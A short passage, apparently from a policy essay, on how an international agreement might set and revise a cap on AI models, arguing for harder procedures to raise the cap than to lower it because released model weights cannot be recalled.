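The clause lets the parties raise the cap only at a full review, after the panel has had up to two years to study the evidence. The agreement could also require a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* warns that learning by adjustment is the wrong method when a decision's outcome is irreversible. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, whereas a government can lift an unnecessary cap later.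 Making the cap almost impossible to raise would go too far, though, because a government stuck with an outdated limit might leave the agreement.
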